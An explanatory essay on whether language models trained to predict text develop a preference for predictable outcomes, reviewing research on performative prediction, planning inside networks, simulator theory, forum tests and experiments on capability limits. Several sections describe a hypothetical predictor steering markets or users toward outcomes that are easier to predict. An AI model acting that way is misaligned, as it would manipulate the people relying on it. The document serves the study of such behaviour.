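A single prediction that affects its own outcome can reveal even a myopic aim. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions that change what they predict "performative" and gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because its model predicts that the customer is likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts stock prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a decline, they sell, and the price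 declines.

A made-up example shows how an aim to predict accurately would matter. Suppose a widely read model publishes the probability that the stock market will fall this year. If it publishes a figure below 50%, investors stay calm and the true probability is 30%. If it publishes a higher figure, enough of them sell to make the true probability 95%. Forecasts of 30% and 95% would therefore both be correct once published, and are called fixed points. The average log loss is 0.88 bits at the first and 0.29 bits at the second, because a near-certain fall is easier to predict than an uncertain year. A predictor that aimed at accuracy and took account of its own influence would publish 95% and cause the fall. It would do so even if it were myopic, meaning that it cared only about its current prediction, because the forecast affects the outcome it predicts.

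Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor might choose forecasts that make the world easier to predict, because the most predictable outcomes needn't be good ones. They note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They would prefer a predictor that ignored the influence of its own forecasts, but they find this property, which they call consequence-blindness, hard to define. A forecast can affect the world through the people who read it, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and by changing which questions people ask next.

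A predictor with no aim of influencing anything could also publish 95%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers an AI that chooses a prediction to match its model of the world, including the effect of publishing that prediction. Such an AI can settle only at a fixed point, and its starting point and search method determine which one. In the stock market example, if it began with a draft forecast of 60%, it would expect a crash, revise the forecast to 95% and stop there. If it began at 40%, it would stop at 30%. One self-fulfilling forecast is therefore weak evidence of an aim. A model regularly choosing the more predictable outcome, whatever its starting point, would be better evidence.

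Text generation is an extreme case of this. At temperature 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model gave it, so every next-token distribution is a fixed point. The expected loss on a sampled token is the entropy of the distribution, which is zero if one token has a probability of 1. A model that aimed to predict its own sampled text as accurately as possible would therefore write the same continuation every time. Base models give varied continuations at temperature 1, so if they have this aim, it doesn't govern their ordinary writing.

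### Preparing for later tokens

During training, the computation behind a prediction can affect later losses, although the prediction itself can't. At each position, the network produces hidden vectors as well as a distribution over the next token, and attention makes those vectors available at later positions. If the network computes something early and stores it in those vectors, a later prediction may improve.

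The mathematics of the training step shows this. Write θᵢ for the parameters as the network uses them at position *i*, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position *j*. The parameters are the same numbers at every position, but labelling each use separately makes it possible to see where the training signal comes from. The slope of the total loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with *j* running from *i* to the end of the text.

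The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction. The terms with *j* greater than *i* favor computation at position *i* that helps predict later tokens, though this may make the current prediction worse. Log loss is therefore myopic only in that it scores each prediction on the next token alone.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters. They distinguished two ways early computation can help later. In pre-caching, the network computes something for a later token that is useless for the current one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the current token, and the results happen to help later. To separate the two, they trained some networks without the terms in which *j* exceeds *i*, so that training did not reward pre-caching.

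The first test was an artificial task that required computing in advance. The network read a series of random numbers and usually just repeated the current one. At random positions, it had to output the sum of a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this if it computes each sine when the number arrives, but it struggles to compute all ten at once. Even when the sum was required at only one position in a hundred, so that each sine had a 90% chance of never being needed, networks with ordinary training computed the sines in advance. Their error was 0.096 on the paper's scale, compared with 1.10 for networks trained without the later terms. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

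Ordinary language needed much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained small networks with GPT-2's design on web text. The log loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without the later terms. A network that couldn't use earlier hidden vectors had a loss of 5.33, so about 94% of the benefit of those vectors remained when nothing in training rewarded pre-caching. Preparing for later tokens also did little to worsen the ordinary network's prediction of the current one. A similar network that received its earlier hidden vectors from a frozen copy of the ordinary network, and so could use all its own computation for the current token, had a loss of 3.26.

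The gap widened with size in Pythia, a family of public base models that the researchers tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started these runs from models that had already been through ordinary training, because their dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. Some of the widening may therefore come from larger models having more earlier training to unlearn. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so we can infer little about them from the small gap in GPT-2.

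### Evidence of planning

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and also make sense. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that they found the model was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the lines, and wrote the second line to end with "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. The model had been through post-training, so this result can't show that log loss is enough to produce planning.

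In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular later word or concept, and also shapes the words before it so that they lead up to it. In the larger models they tested from the Qwen-3 family, a representation of the word "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a". A network can't predict "an" reliably without information about the word after it, so this small amount of planning lowers the loss on the next token. With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

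In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran two tests on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break. The probes did better on larger models in all three families. But finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so they also replaced those activations with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

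Only Gemma-3-27B switched often, in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The estimate comes from five pairs of couplets and has a wide confidence interval, from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although the probes could read the rhyme there. Both models did switch when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, which suggests that they look back at that word as they write. Ma and Rui report a similar pattern in earlier work. *What's the plan?* (2026) shifted activations towards a different rhyme and found that most open models of up to about 30 billion parameters kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

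How far ahead a network prepares depends on the text. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary passages, the probes did worse the further ahead the target token was, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared strings from an artificial grammar, where nearby symbols mostly determine the next one, with a path-finding task. The networks' early computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens in the grammar, but about much later tokens in the path task. Some networks in the path task were trained only to predict the next token, so next-token training was enough to produce the longer preparation.

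A model could develop all of this planning without aiming to make text predictable. In the couplets that people write, the words of the second line lead up to the rhyme, so a network that works out a likely rhyme early will predict those words better. The results are also evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can't look ahead, although in most of these models the planning is short or absent.

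### Whose text the model continues

According to Conjecture, any preparation a network makes for a line of verse, an argument or a villain's scheme serves the aims of whatever the prompt describes. Conjecture calls the trained network a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of people, who have goals, and of rocks, which don't, without favouring any of those goals. A network that works this way writes both the hero's plan and the villain's, and ends a scene when such scenes usually end.

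Conjecture calls this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any level of skill, within the limits of its own ability. After a transcript of games between beginners, for example, the best prediction of the next move may be a blunder. The aim that best describes what the text achieves therefore changes with the prompt, while the training objective stays the same. On this account, a prompt that suggests an eccentric author produces eccentric text, and the model has no preference for predictability to overcome.

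Conjecture considers a rival description, attributed to the writer Gwern, in which the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. It replies that this is like describing physics as an agent that cares only about following the laws of physics. The existence of such an agent is an additional hypothesis, and Conjecture had seen no evidence for it. This argument from simplicity is reasonable as long as both descriptions imply the same outputs. They would imply different outputs where a role player could gain by changing its role, for instance by turning a difficult scene into an easy one.

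The simulator account describes a network that does what log loss rewards. Conjecture applies it on the condition that training produced such a network. The account fits a base model better than an assistant that was also trained on scores of its answers. Hubinger and colleagues are likewise unsure whether prediction is the best way to describe models after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

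### Whether the writers' ability sets a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict people's text is not limited to their ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The page's author only had to multiply 89 and 97, but a model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplication when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, but a model that predicts the section has to anticipate the result.

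Yudkowsky also distinguishes the ability to predict mistakes from a tendency to make them. An actress who knows someone well enough to predict his errors can play him, errors included, without being as prone to error herself. A model may therefore be more capable than its output shows. When a prompt suggests an average writer, a better predictor imitates average writing more accurately.

One critic replied to Yudkowsky's essay that the difficulty of a task in the limit is weak evidence of what a network will learn. Human brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input, which is just as hard in the limit, and some people try to predict lottery numbers without getting any good at it. Training devotes a network's limited resources to whatever reduces the loss most. Yudkowsky answered that he was rejecting only the claim that training on human text can't produce abilities beyond those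 of the writers. His examples refute that claim, but they don't show how far beyond the writers any particular model gets.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that when a prompt asks for work beyond any human author, the best prediction may be text by an AI, because no person is likely to have written it. The output would resemble what the model predicts such an AI would write, which its users may not want.

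Another reply to Yudkowsky describes a case in which next-token training does limit what a model writes. The reply uses cryptographic hashes, but the same argument applies to the list of primes. A person adds a line to the list by picking two large primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. A model could imitate this only by picking two primes internally before writing the first digit, and log loss discourages that. During training, the next line almost never contains the primes the model would have picked, so the model gets a lower loss by spreading its probability over many digits than by favoring the digits of their product. When it generates a line, it therefore writes a plausible large number that it can't factor, followed by two numbers that don't multiply to give it. A perfect predictor would factor the number and finish the line correctly, so the failure comes from combining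 this loss with limited computation. If the prompt asks for the primes first and the product last, the difficulty largely disappears, because the model only has to multiply.

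## Tests for a preference for predictable text

A preference for predictable text should show up where two answers fit the prompt equally well but one leads to text that is much harder to predict. In 2024, a member of an AI safety forum tested for this with a guessing game. The model had to guess whether the user was thinking of "1" or "0". In one version, it had to write "1" to guess 1 and the word "zero" to guess 0. In the other, it had to write a string of random letters to guess 0.

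GPT-4 answered the "zero" prompt with "1" and "zero" equally often. With the random-letters prompt, it never wrote random letters. It answered "1" or "0", although the prompt hadn't offered "0". The user regenerated each answer ten times and found the same pattern with a few reworded prompts. Google's Gemini Advanced behaved the same way, except that it gave one answer more often than the other to the "zero" prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3 also gave both answers to the "zero" prompt, but it answered the other prompt with a different string of random letters every time.

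### Preference or temperature

Twenty evenly random letters have a log loss of about 94 bits, while "1" followed by the end of the answer has almost none. A model that chose its answers to keep its own loss low would never write the letters. It would also have no reason to split its answers evenly between "1" and "zero", because an even choice adds 1 bit of loss on average and always writing the same word adds none. GPT-4's even split is therefore evidence that it does not choose its answers only to minimise its own loss.

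A weaker preference fits GPT-4 better. If a model halved an answer's odds for every 20 bits of loss in the text that the answer commits the model to, it would still choose "1" and "zero" equally often, since both are short and predictable. The odds of the random string would fall by a factor of 26, and the model would write it about 4% of the time.

At temperature 1, an accurate predictor with no preference would write the random string half the time, and ten answers in a row without it would happen about once in a thousand times. The forum user assumed that ChatGPT ran at a temperature close to 1. If the temperature was lower, such a predictor would write the random string much less often, because temperature acts on individual tokens, not whole answers. "1" is a single token with a probability of 0.5. The random string can start with any of 26 letters, so each possible first letter has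 a probability of only about 0.019. Lowering the temperature favours "1" over the 26 letters, even though their probabilities also add up to 0.5.

At temperature *T*, the odds of the random string against "1" are 26 to the power of (1 − 1/*T*). This calculation, which is not from the forum thread, assumes one token per letter and a model that starts from exactly even probabilities.

| Temperature | Share of answers with random letters | Chance of none in ten answers |
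|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 69% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the result the user saw is the most likely one. The rewordings make a temperature of 0.7 less plausible, because thirty answers without random letters would then have a probability of about 0.1%. The "zero" prompt can't help test these explanations, because two equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature.

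The size of the effect depends on how the random string starts. Real vocabularies contain many multi-letter tokens. If 676 two-letter tokens were equally likely to come first, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the share of random strings to about 6%. If the model strongly favoured four openings, the share would be 36%. If the string always began with a quotation mark, the temperature wouldn't change the share.

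So a weak preference and a temperature of 0.5 both predict 4%, and ten or thirty samples of GPT-4 can't distinguish them. The temperature may also be irrelevant, because post-training may have already given "1" nearly all the probability. The entry *mode collapse* on the writer Gwern's website uses that term for the loss of variety in models after post-training, and describes models whose samples look the same at every temperature. The token probabilities would settle this, but the chat interfaces don't display them.

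Claude 3's answers fit neither explanation. An accurate predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 or below would write random letters at most half the time, and a model with a preference for predictable text would write them less often than that. Such a preference would also favour repeating the same "random" string every time, which Claude didn't do. One reply in the thread attributed the difference to post-training, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human ratings and Anthropic probably trained Claude on ratings from an AI. This seems the best guess. Claude's one-sided answers show that an assistant can have a strong habit on this prompt that is unrelated to predictability, and GPT-4 may have had the opposite habit, such as giving people readable answers.

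### Steering away from offensive text

In 2022, two researchers ran a larger test on OpenAI's GPT-3 base models and on four InstructGPT models, which are post-trained versions of GPT-3. Their prompts asked for one of two answers, labeled A and B, with equal probability. One answer was harmless, and the other contained profanity or false claims. The researchers recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. This avoided the temperature problem, because they didn't have to sample and each answer began with a single neutral token.

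The researchers used over 1,000 prompts, made by inserting about 32 pairs of answers into about 25 templates. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably towards the label of the harmless answer, compared with the base models and with control prompts in which both answers were the same kind. The researchers advise treating their error bars as somewhat too narrow, because the prompts reuse the same answer pairs and templates.

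The researchers first took the result as a sign that the models were non-myopic, meaning that they gave up accuracy on one token to do better on later ones. They later withdrew this reading because a model could learn to avoid any label next to offensive text in the prompt without predicting what it would have to write afterwards. They also corrected their description of the models as products of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained most of the models by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had given the top score.

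Commenters questioned whether such a test could detect the property at all. If a prompt introduces a dialogue in which an AI never says anything offensive, an accurate next-token predictor would avoid the label of the offensive answer because that answer doesn't fit the description. The researchers agreed and said that only steering without such a prompt would count. A commenter responded that a developer could train a second model to imitate the prompted one, and the second model would steer in the same way without the prompt.

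Another commenter objected to the definition, arguing that under a proper loss such as log loss, the best forecast of the next several tokens is the chain of best next-token forecasts, so a model gains nothing by giving up accuracy on one token to improve its accuracy on others. The earlier example of letters about the war shows that this argument holds for training on fixed text, but not for training that scores a model on its own writing.

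A third argument in the discussion was that a model must be non-myopic if it works out an upcoming noun before choosing "a" or "an". The researchers replied that this inference, like the planning described earlier, helps the model predict the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* likewise distinguishes thinking about the future from valuing it.

The steering test has a more basic weakness as evidence about predictable text. The prompt contained both answers in full, so the model could copy either one with almost no log loss. A preference for predictable text would therefore not lead it to choose the polite answer over the rude one. The test may instead have detected a preference for text that raters liked.

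The same researchers sketched a design that does address predictability and suits base models. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and one of those times it is followed by a strange symbol and then a very long run of the letter "a". An accurate predictor gives the symbol a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "this". A model that favoured predictable text would choose the symbol more often, because the run of "a"s is very easy to predict. They thought searching a real training corpus for such cases would be laborious. Training a small model on a corpus with planted examples would avoid the search.

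### Tests of the training method

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked which training methods produce systems that make their own future task easier. They built two very simple environments in which a system could do this.

In the prediction test, a program repeatedly guesses two numbers drawn at random around zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now but makes one number in the next round certain. The equivalent in text is writing a slightly wrong word because the text that follows it is easy to predict.

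Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent passed, meaning they kept guessing near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. The programs often failed when the population was large. Gradient descent adjusts a guess using only the loss on that guess, but selecting the best-performing copies also favours those that have made their own targets easier to guess.

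The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Compared with cooperating, defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. A learner set to count only the current reward should therefore defect. Learners trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the learner usually repeating its last move. Cooperation then mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and loses half a point. Cooperation therefore gets the higher estimate, although the learner does no planning and gives no weight to future rewards.

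These results support the argument that pre-training doesn't reward steering, but they also show how narrow that argument is. Language models learn by gradient descent on text they can't affect, which is close to the condition that passed. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest loss on a fixed set of documents is still selecting among models, but no model can make those documents easier to predict. Keeping the model whose users behave most predictably could reward steering, because a model can influence its users.

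One of the researchers later discussed on a forum how to apply the prisoner's dilemma test to a pre-trained language model. The test evaluates training methods, not finished models, so somebody has to tell the model what the goal is. If the prompt states the goal, the result may depend on the wording. The researcher preferred to fine-tune the model in the game with rewards for the current round only, and would treat persistent cooperation as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system. A commenter replied that the model might cooperate because it was imitating the far-sighted people in its training data, and that nobody yet had a way to distinguish such imitation from far-sightedness in the model itself. Suggested remedies included using an invented language, different enough from the training data that simple imitation wouldn't carry over. The Q-learning result is another reason for caution,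 since fine-tuning with Q-learning could itself produce the cooperation.

### Poems that drift back to rhyme

According to *mode collapse*, post-trained models refuse to write unrhymed verse and subtly steer unrhymed input towards rhyme. A reply in the thread about the guessing game says that when such a model is asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme, it complies for a few lines, drifts, and ends in regular rhyme. The reply says a base model writes the unrhymed poem and then continues with other text that might follow it on a web page, such as a blog post or comments.

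A model's drift into rhyme could reflect a preference for predictable text, because rhyme narrows the choice of the last word in a line. If next-token training had produced that preference, base models should drift into rhyme too. If the observation that they don't holds, it points to training after pre-training as the cause. *Mysteries of mode collapse* makes the same argument about unfounded confidence in one outcome, which log loss doesn't reward.

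The proposed explanation for the rhymes is that raters score rhyming verse highly, and that a model which receives tokens rather than sounds scores best by keeping to rhymes it has memorised. Its proponent presents this as a theory, and has also considered a more mundane possibility, that raters marked down any poem that didn't rhyme.

The evidence in these discussions is thin. One forum user gave OpenAI's davinci-002 a line announcing a non-rhyming poem in free verse. The model added the title "PIZZA" and wrote unrhymed lines that trailed off into unrelated text. When the user gave GPT-4 the same line and title in ChatGPT, it rhymed throughout. This compares only one poem from each model, and the models differ in size and generation as well as in post-training. In February 2024, another user got an unrhymed poem from GPT-4 by first asking it whether a rhyming poem would be a good response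 to a request for a non-rhyming one. Later that year, the first user estimated that ChatGPT now complied close to half the time, and said that it took about ten attempts to get a meaningful sample.

It is also unclear which kind of post-training would be responsible. *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the extreme confidence of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but its author later corrected this, because OpenAI hadn't trained that model with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from Conjecture, reports that the findings didn't reproduce in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and that some RLHF models had higher-entropy outputs than base models. Commenters weren't convinced and pointed to the similarity of ChatGPT's poems.

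### What would settle it

A model's own text can be easy for it to predict even if the model has no preference for predictable text. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) finds that generated text is exceptionally predictable for the model that wrote it, and more so with narrower sampling. This happens because each sampled token was one to which the model gave a fair probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many plausible next steps a model has at each point and found that the number often falls as the text goes on, which doesn't require a preference either.

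A decisive test would measure whether a model gives a token less probability because the text that would follow it is unpredictable. Cao and colleagues use the term "future entropy" for the entropy of all the text still to come, given the text so far. They estimate it by sampling many continuations and averaging their total log loss. A researcher could estimate future entropy after "1" and after the first random letter, then check whether the model's probability of starting the random text falls further below one half when the difference between the two estimates is larger.

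In the guessing game, the length of the random string would serve this purpose. The table compares an accurate predictor sampled at temperature 0.5 with a model sampled at temperature 1 that has the weak preference described earlier, which halves an answer's odds for every 20 bits. The assumptions are the same as before.

| Letters requested | Temperature 0.5, no preference | Temperature 1, weak preference |
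|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 31% |
| 20 | 4% | 4% |
| 40 | 4% | 0.15% |

Temperature affects only the choice of the first letter, so its effect does not depend on length, whereas a preference for predictable text grows stronger with every letter. Reading the token probabilities directly would remove the effect of temperature, and putting a neutral label before each answer, as in the steering test, would reduce the whole choice to one token.

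A model might still avoid long strings of gibberish because raters disliked them. To check this, a researcher could put a meaningless string in the prompt and ask the model to copy it. Copied gibberish is as unpleasant to read as new gibberish but almost perfectly predictable, so a model that copied gibberish but avoided producing new gibberish would be responding to unpredictability.

The comparison also has to include a base model and the post-trained models made from it, since otherwise nobody can tell which stage of training produced the result. Ten samples per prompt are far too few. When only samples are available, it takes about 800 samples to distinguish a 45% share from an even split with reasonable reliability.

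No test of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), which compared the entropy of next-token distributions in matched base and post-trained models. When the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B was given answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other models, its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. The base version showed almost no difference on the same texts. Each of the five post-trained models had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the result wasn't due to Llama's answers being easier for every model to predict.

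In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, the gap was essentially absent in the base model and appeared with supervised fine-tuning. Across models, it rose from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats per token (roughly 0.14–0.58 bits) at about 70 billion.

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model which acts on its own outputs might benefit from keeping its distributions narrow, because that reduces the noise from sampling. This would be close to a preference for predictable text, and it would come from post-training. But they measured the models' confidence while reading a given text, and didn't give them a choice between an easy continuation and a hard one. A simpler mechanism accounts for part of the effect. The entropy of the next prediction tends to fall when the latest token is less surprising than expected, even in the base model. In the base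 version of Llama, entropy stayed roughly level during generation at temperature 1 and fell steadily at lower temperatures.

With little change, one of their experiments could test for a preference for predictable text. They gave Llama open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. In all eight subjects, the post-trained model's answers covered far fewer topics than the base model's. Estimating the future entropy of each possible topic would show whether the post-trained model's topics are the ones that are easiest to write about predictably.

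## Tasks whose correct answer is an unlikely piece of text

In the guessing game, the model could choose between two acceptable answers. Other tasks have only one correct answer, and it may be a string of words that hardly anyone would write. A person who can reverse a list of words can do it whether or not the result makes sense. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that language models would do worse when it doesn't, because developers train them mainly to predict text. ("Autoregression" in the title means next-word prediction.)

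McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five assistants: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Their 2023 preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, had covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described each task in plain words, didn't ask for step-by-step working, and set the temperature to 0. The scores come from models from 2023 and early 2024.

### Eleven simple tasks

| Task | What the model had to do |
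|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Decode a message by moving each letter 13 places back in the alphabet |
| Keyboard cipher | Replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard |
| Pig Latin | Move each word's opening consonants to its end and add "ay" |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it |
| Reversal | Write a list of words in reverse order |
| Acronyms | Join the first letters of the words in a list |
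| Sorting | Put a list of words in alphabetical order |
| Counting | Count the words or letters in a list |
| Linear function | Multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32 |
| Multiplication | Multiply two three-digit numbers |
| Birthdays | Give a public figure's date of birth |

Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless expected accuracy to depend on how likely the correct output is as a piece of text, how common the task is on the internet, and, less reliably, how likely the input is.

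To vary how likely the correct output was, the researchers took sentences from a news service, replaced some words to make the sentences improbable but still grammatical, and then shuffled the words. A question about building a bridge became one about dogs climbing a jungle, which was then shuffled into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The inputs were designed so that a correct answer would restore one of these versions. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the likely and the shuffled sentences.

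| Task | Likely output | Unlikely output |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reversal | 97% | 53% |
| Article swapping | 83% | 2% |

The researchers ran this comparison on five of the tasks. Output probability had a statistically significant effect for every combination of model and task except two. The exceptions were Gemini on ciphers, where it decoded no messages, and Claude 3 on acronyms, where its accuracy did not clearly differ with output probability.

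Counting gave a similar result. The models were often most accurate when the answer was a multiple of ten, because people write those numbers most. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29. A longer list isn't easier to count, so the difference probably comes from how often "30" appears in ordinary text.

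Language models receive tokens rather than letters, but this probably doesn't explain their trouble with ciphers, because the researchers tested the models' spelling and found that they knew how their tokens were spelled. Tokens also don't obviously explain why GPT-4 reversed a list of whole words much better when the result made sense. The researchers didn't give the tasks to people, but they suspect that people show the same effects more weakly.

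### Prior odds and evidence

In another test, the researchers replaced "changed" with "chanted" in a sentence about names being changed for security reasons, then encoded the sentence. GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". On sentences like this, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the encoded message is proportional to the output's prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior is how probable the output is without considering the message, and the likelihood is how probable the message would be if that output were correct. A network that decoded perfectly would give "changed" a likelihood of zero, so its prior would make no difference. Real networks decode imperfectly, so they give "changed" some likelihood and may output it because its prior is larger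 than that of the correct answer.

Suppose the prior probability of "changed" is 1,000 times that of "chanted", and the evidence in the message favours "chanted" by 100 to 1. The model should then treat "changed" as 1,000/100, or 10, times as likely as "chanted". With those odds, it writes "changed" every time at temperature 0 and "chanted" about once in eleven attempts at temperature 1.

In the cipher, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the two words differ by one letter. With a simplifying assumption that isn't from the paper, we can work out how accurately a model has to decode. Suppose the model decodes a letter wrongly with probability ε, and each of the 25 wrong letters is equally likely. When it decodes the fifth letter as "t", the evidence favours "chanted" over "changed" by (1 − ε) to ε/25.

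| Error rate per letter | Evidence for "chanted" | Result with a prior of 1,000 to 1 against it | Share of "chanted" at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 to 1 | "changed" by 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 2.4% | about 1,000 to 1 | about even | 50% |
| 1% | 2,475 to 1 | "chanted" by 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 24,975 to 1 | "chanted" by 25 to 1 | 96% |

A model that decodes four letters in five correctly still gets this word wrong at temperature 0, while one that decodes 99 in 100 correctly gets it right. More capable models should therefore make this kind of error less often, because they extract stronger evidence from the same message. That evidence can keep growing as decoding improves, but the prior odds stop rising once the model has learned how much more common "changed" is, because log loss penalises exaggerated probabilities.

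Log loss also penalizes this error. When people post coded messages with their solutions, the solutions nearly always match the messages, so the model with the lowest loss would write "chanted". GPT-4 wrote "changed" because it is an imperfect predictor.

The comparison between models fits this account. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but output probability affected the accuracy of both. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step on the ciphers also raised its accuracy but did not remove this effect.

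### Common and rare versions of a task

Bayes' rule also suggests that models should do worse on rare tasks. A model trained on few examples of a task can't estimate the likelihoods well, so its answers depend more on the prior.

The clearest evidence comes from shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is a common way to hide spoilers online. It occurs over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12, which is no harder to decode by hand. The other common shifts are 1, the simplest, and 3, which Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but it also did best at 13.

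Rot-13 has an advantage besides being common. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 back, and every example of encoding is also an example of decoding. Shifts of 1 and 3 lack this advantage, but GPT-4 still handled them far better than the rare shifts.

When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often wrote a well-known saying or quotation. For example, it decoded a message about a professor who had founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule predicts this for a model that gets almost no evidence from the message, because its answer then comes from the prior, and famous quotations have a high prior.

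Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. All five models formed acronyms from the first letters of words much better than from the second letters. They also sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order, which the researchers estimate is 150 times rarer in internet text. Three of the models could often multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

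Versions of Pig Latin differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". The researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 mentions of these versions, respectively, in a large text collection, and invented a fifth version, "andsay", that didn't appear in the collection. When the models translated English into Pig Latin, they tended to be more accurate with the versions that were mentioned more often, even though all five treat most words identically.

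The probability of the input mattered much less. GPT-4 encoded 21% of likely sentences in rot-13 correctly and 11% of unlikely ones, but on most tasks the effect was small or absent. The exception was birthdays, where all five models did much better on more likely inputs. No procedure can derive a person's birthday from their name, so the fact has to be in the model's training data.

### Reasoning models

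Writing out the intermediate steps should strengthen the evidence, because a model that has already written "t" in its working is less likely to write "changed". How much it helps depends on what the model writes. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reproduces some of GPT-4o's attempts at shift ciphers. In one, GPT-4o listed every letter with its replacement and decoded the message correctly. In another, it stated the right rule, a shift of 3, but decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", so GPT-4o got the second word right but wrote a real English word in place of the first. This is the same kind of error as "changed", though one example proves little.

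OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of their study on o1-preview. On the cipher, its accuracy was 92% for the most likely outputs and 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 did particularly well at swapping articles, but output probability still affected its performance on all four tasks they repeated.

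OpenAI's o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct output was unlikely. OpenAI hides the reasoning but reports how many tokens it takes.

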